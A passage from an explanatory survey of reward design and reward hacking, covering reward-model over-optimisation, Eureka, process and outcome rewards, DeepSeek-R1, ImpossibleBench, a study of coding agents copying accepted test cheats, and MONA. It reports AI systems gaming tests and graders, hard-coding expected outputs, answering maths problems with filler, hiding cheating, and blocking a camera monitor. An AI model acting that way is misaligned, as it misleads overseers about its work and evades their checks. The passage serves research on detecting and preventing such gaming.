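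Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. The language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance from where they started. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploited proxies more. The two results are only loosely comparable, though, because Gao and colleagues tried just two sizes in this test and measured both at equal distances, while a more capable learner may also move further from its starting point.

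Later work extends the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly as

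√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly, too. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Their formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, again with a large model standing in for people.

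### How people write rewards

Researchers who write a reward by hand can check it before training. Knox and colleagues checked the rewards in published work on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information.

One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its journey with a car that stays parked. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the crash scored higher.

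A second check is to calculate how much crash risk the reward permits. Suppose a 10-kilometre journey earns 100 points for progress and staying parked earns 0. With a crash penalty of 10, a car that crashes halfway scores 40 points, more than the parked car. Raising the penalty to 10,050 gives the crash a return of −10,000. Driving then breaks even with parking at 100 successful journeys per crash, or about 1,000 kilometres between crashes, so even a penalty that looks enormous can permit very dangerous driving.

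Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Small crash penalties are practical because a new agent crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move, as it may with evolved controllers. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the task's definition but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves.

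At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These behavioural terms can work against safety when another car behaves unpredictably and the best response is to change lanes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating driving rewards, and noted that some of Knox and colleagues' checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain this complex.

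All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice by asking 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

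Over half of the participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Each drink earns another 0.3, while going to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing a point at every step.

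Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was without working out what the rewards would add up to. Nearly all (97%) added guidance beyond the task score, although every available algorithm could learn from that score alone.

Rewards also became overfit to the learning algorithm that people tested them with. One reward led to a total task score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The grid world is only one task, but it is a simple one, and people can make more mistakes when designing rewards for harder tasks.

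### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the trial and error to a language model, GPT-4. Their system evolves reward functions:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a controller on each one.
3. The computer scores every trained controller with a fitness function that came with the benchmark.
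4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each of its terms changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.
5. The cycle runs for five rounds, and the whole search runs five times.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who designed the tasks.

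GPT-4's reward functions encoded assumptions about method, such as that fingertips should be close to the object they are turning. GPT-4 did not define success, which for 20 of the tasks was a simple success-or-failure measure written by people. Eureka therefore combines two classes of score. Each training run uses something like a tailored function, and an aggregate function determines which of these are kept.

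Selecting rewards by the benchmark's own function gives some protection against gaming. If a controller exploits GPT-4's reward without doing the task, it scores badly on the benchmark's function and the reward is discarded. But the loop can't detect a controller that exploits the benchmark's function itself. Ma and colleagues also used that function to compare Eureka with the human experts, so the headline results can't show how often controllers exploited it.

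Later systems change who defines success. *RDA* (2026) adds visual analysis of the robot's movements, whereas Eureka gives the language model only numbers. Visual analysis could expose a robot that scores well while doing something odd, though a judge that relies on images can make the same mistake as the people who took a false grasp for a real one because they saw it from a bad angle. The version of Eureka that *RDA* uses for comparison still includes the task's success condition in the prompt.

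*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several other successors. One has a language model write critic programs that compare stretches of behaviour, then adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit the critics' preferences. Another designs rewards for a racing agent without using a fitness function during the search, and trains only the candidates most consistent with earlier preferences. The choice of reward then depends on judgements that may be wrong, which brings back the risk of over-optimising a learned proxy.

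*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gives the model a larger role in its adaptation of Eureka. GPT-6 Astra builds the task environment and the evaluator before it writes any rewards, then compares the candidates and decides how to revise them. The search runs for two rounds of two candidates. The person supplies little more than the request, so the model's assumptions shape every part of the score. If the model misinterprets the task, the reward and the evaluator may share the mistake, and a high score would not reveal it.

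To measure gaming in such systems, researchers would again need an independent test of success. They would also have to keep the model from accessing it, because coding agents sometimes game the tests meant to check their work, as Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed in *EvilGenie*.

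## Outcome and process rewards in language models

A language model working on a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line, then gives an answer. An outcome reward scores only the answer, while a process reward scores each line.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which outcome and process rewards give different results. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. The answer is right, so an outcome reward gives it full marks, but a process reward marks the second line as wrong.

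Outcome rewards resemble aggregate fitness functions, which score only what a robot achieved, and process rewards resemble behavioural ones, but the comparison fails in several ways. A behavioural term that rewards driving straight favours one strategy, whereas a process reward can accept any correct step, whatever the method. An outcome reward for maths usually needs an answer key, so somebody must already have solved the problem, whereas counting the objects a robot has brought to a nest requires no known solution. A robot's movements are its behaviour, but Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation inside the network.

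Language models and evolved controllers differ most in their starting point. Evolution usually begins with random controllers, which may never succeed at a hard task. A language model already trained to predict a huge amount of text can often solve some of the problems before it receives any rewards, which eases the bootstrap problem.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. Their outcome-based training worked much like evolution. In each of up to five rounds, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the computer kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them. The process-based alternative trained the model to copy complete solutions written by people, which in evolutionary robotics would count as training data.

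They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning still contained a mistake.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

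The two methods got almost the same number of answers right, and the outcome method needed only a final number from a person instead of a full solution. But more of its right answers had faulty reasoning. The size of that gap is uncertain because human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In the first two rows, the gap is about 3 percentage points if reasoning counts as faulty only when both raters objected, and about 14 if one objection is enough.

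The reward model in the last two rows is a separate network that estimates whether a solution is correct. It was trained only on final answers, but its estimates matched people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where a bad process can more easily lead to a result that people rate highly.

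*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems than the earlier work and collected far more labels for single steps, about 800,000 compared with fewer than 10,000. Its process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. One step that is probably wrong therefore gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

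The computer picked the highest-scoring solution from a large pool. With the process reward model, it solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and maths exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% using a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% using a majority vote.

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of label. Process labels again gave better results, at every amount of data. The researchers think the earlier near-tie arose because a small amount of process feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

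However, they deliberately did not use the process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore concern how well a process reward model can judge solutions, and don't show what happens when a model is trained to raise the scores it gives.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models against a reward on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward came entirely from fixed rules. One part of the reward checked the answer against a key or ran the program against tests, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format.

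For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The computer turned each reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training made responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all the formats are correct, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. This is the bootstrap problem again, for a single question.

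At the start of training, R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school maths contest. If it had had the same chance of success on every training question, at least one of 16 responses would have been right about 93% of the time. With the 1-in-10,000 success rate of the earlier peg example, the figure would be 0.16%. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the good start to the large amount of maths and code in the text the model first learned from. Most of the prior knowledge about how to reason was therefore in the model rather than the reward.

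After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the same contest. It wrote longer solutions, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common, even though no part of the reward was specifically for checking its work.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether for scoring answers or steps, because they found that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the models also took considerable resources and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that the team tried process rewards early on but dropped them because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

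For R1-Zero, the team also skipped the usual first stage of training on example solutions. They hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model discovers, which is close to the argument Nelson and colleagues made for aggregate selection.

Rewarding only the answer also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, sometimes with English and Chinese mixed together. For the finished model, R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, but people preferred the result. The added reward is a goal refiner in Doncieux's terms, because it changes what counts as a good solution.

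For ordinary requests, which have no answer key, R1's team also used a learned reward for helpfulness. In one run, this reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps.

### Gaming a process reward

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that part of the trouble with process rewards came from how the training algorithm adds them up. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Take a response with three lines of planning, which the reward model likes, followed by two lines of incorrect working:

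| Line | Reward | Credit by summing | Credit by lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Planning | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Planning | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing gives the opening lines positive credit even though the solution failed. In the real experiments, models learned to plan without ever attempting a solution. Training had gone wrong by step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% at the start to about 30%.

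Cheng and colleagues instead gave the worst line's reward to every line up to and including it, and no reward to later lines. This stopped the endless planning, but with process rewards alone the model began gaming the reward in a different way at around training step 270. It answered maths questions with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The reward model scored each line without information about whether more lines followed, and a polite remark contained no mistake to penalise. An unsuitable baseline in the credit calculation led to another form of gaming, in which the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

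A small amount of outcome reward helped most. The researchers trained three models on about 8,000 problems, one with process rewards only, one with outcome rewards only, and one with process rewards plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Process only | Outcome only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
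| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With process rewards, the models also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps they needed with outcome rewards. Early guidance gives the same advantage in evolution. The table somewhat overstates how well process rewards worked, because it reports the best version of each model saved during training, and for the process-only runs that was probably one from before the gaming began. The largest gain in the last column, the combined reward's 5-point lead over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also needs some caution because 4.5 of those points come from a single contest benchmark.

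Still, these results qualify DeepSeek's verdict, since a process reward can speed up learning if something else checks the outcome. But in a run with process rewards doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses. The answer check passed them because they ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Rewards from a checklist

DeepSeek's researchers say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. One approach is a rubric reward, in which a person or a language model writes a checklist for each request and another model judges which items a response satisfies. The reward is the weighted share of items satisfied.

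A rubric for a question about a severe headache might give 5 points for naming the warning signs that call for a doctor, 3 for asking about medication, and 2 for plain language. A response that does everything except name the warning signs earns 5 out of 10. Rubrics are closest to tailored fitness functions, since they give partial credit and their author chooses the weights. They can reward both outcome and process, because an item may concern the advice itself or the reasoning behind it.

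Rubric rewards also share the weaknesses of tailored functions. If the judge only checks whether each item is mentioned, a response that buries the warning signs in a long list of everything that could be relevant may earn all 10 points. A more detailed checklist closes some of these gaps, but its author has to know more about what a good response contains. Because the judge is a model, a rubric reward is also exposed to the problem DeepSeek had with its helpfulness reward.

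### Tests that no honest program can pass

Rule-based outcome rewards are harder to game than a learned judge, but only if the rule checks the right thing. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, are often scored with a set of tests. Reports from 2025, including one by the evaluation group METR, describe agents that rewrote the tests, exploited the grading code, or wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs.

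In an ordinary benchmark, a cheat and a real solution can both pass, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, avoids most of this work. Each problem contains a test with a wrong expected value, so every correct program fails it. An agent that passes the test has almost certainly violated the instructions.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these problems to study whether agents pick up cheating from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The instructions told every agent not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents could therefore always respond honestly by stopping, but this did not earn a pass.

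Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one statement in the team instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

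From the second round on, agents could read what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats shown.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

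Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. This may not hold for the whole model family. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents seem to treat the accepted label partly as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also learn a working method from seeing the cheat, which may be why rejection gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

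Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The cheating did not always continue. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

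These rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat at work, because the tasks could not be passed honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They do show that a model that looks safe when tested alone can cheat alongside other agents. Unlike evolution, the experiments did not select for higher scores, because they involved no training. The models already had the tendency to cheat, and a few words about what the system accepts were enough to trigger it.

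Reward hacking that a model learns on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. Vaid cites several studies that found this, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Penalising visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide it.

### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

Besides speeding up learning, a process reward can remove an assistant's incentive to change its users' preferences. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. It might gradually steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, because higher ratings later would reward the earlier steering. If people instead score each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in their preferences don't affect the reward for that action.

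Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges the first step of a task by

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. MONA judges it by

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only along lines that make sense to the overseer.

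The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, but nothing for covering the whole problem. If thorough tests earn 1 point and the program passes 60% of them, the total is 1.6. If very simple tests also earn 1 point and the program passes them all, the total is 2, so ordinary training favours the simple tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn the same, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached higher measured rewards, but the MONA models wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

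The second environment was an invented set of loan applications. The model first summarised an application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models from ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the tone of the summary and many of the decisions changed too. MONA models scored about as high as was possible without using nationality, and changing it made no difference.

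The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same.

In the third environment, a simulated agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the trial when a block went in. Each block in the hole added 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01. An agent that did the task in 5 moves would score 0.95. An agent that blocked the camera's view with one block and then pushed both blocks in would score 1.85 after 15 moves. Agents that optimised over many moves learned to block the camera, while fully short-sighted agents with good approval did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents sometimes had to look a few moves further ahead to succeed, but within some range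 they could do so without cheating.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality again became a factor. Even an overseer who only predicts results can cause the same problem. They point out that traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without ever mentioning the reason.

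MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, which is the kind of cheat Vaid's agents copied from each other. The model may also learn to make a bad step look good to the overseer. Designers can make the steps smaller and easier to judge, but they still need another way to catch bad ones.

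MONA also gives up some good strategies. The bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whereas MONA is meant to change it. Even the plan with the highest return isn't worth learning if the overseer can't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have found that move.

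In Go, that would be a pure loss, because winning is what the designer wants. When the reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a loophole, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking people could still mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.
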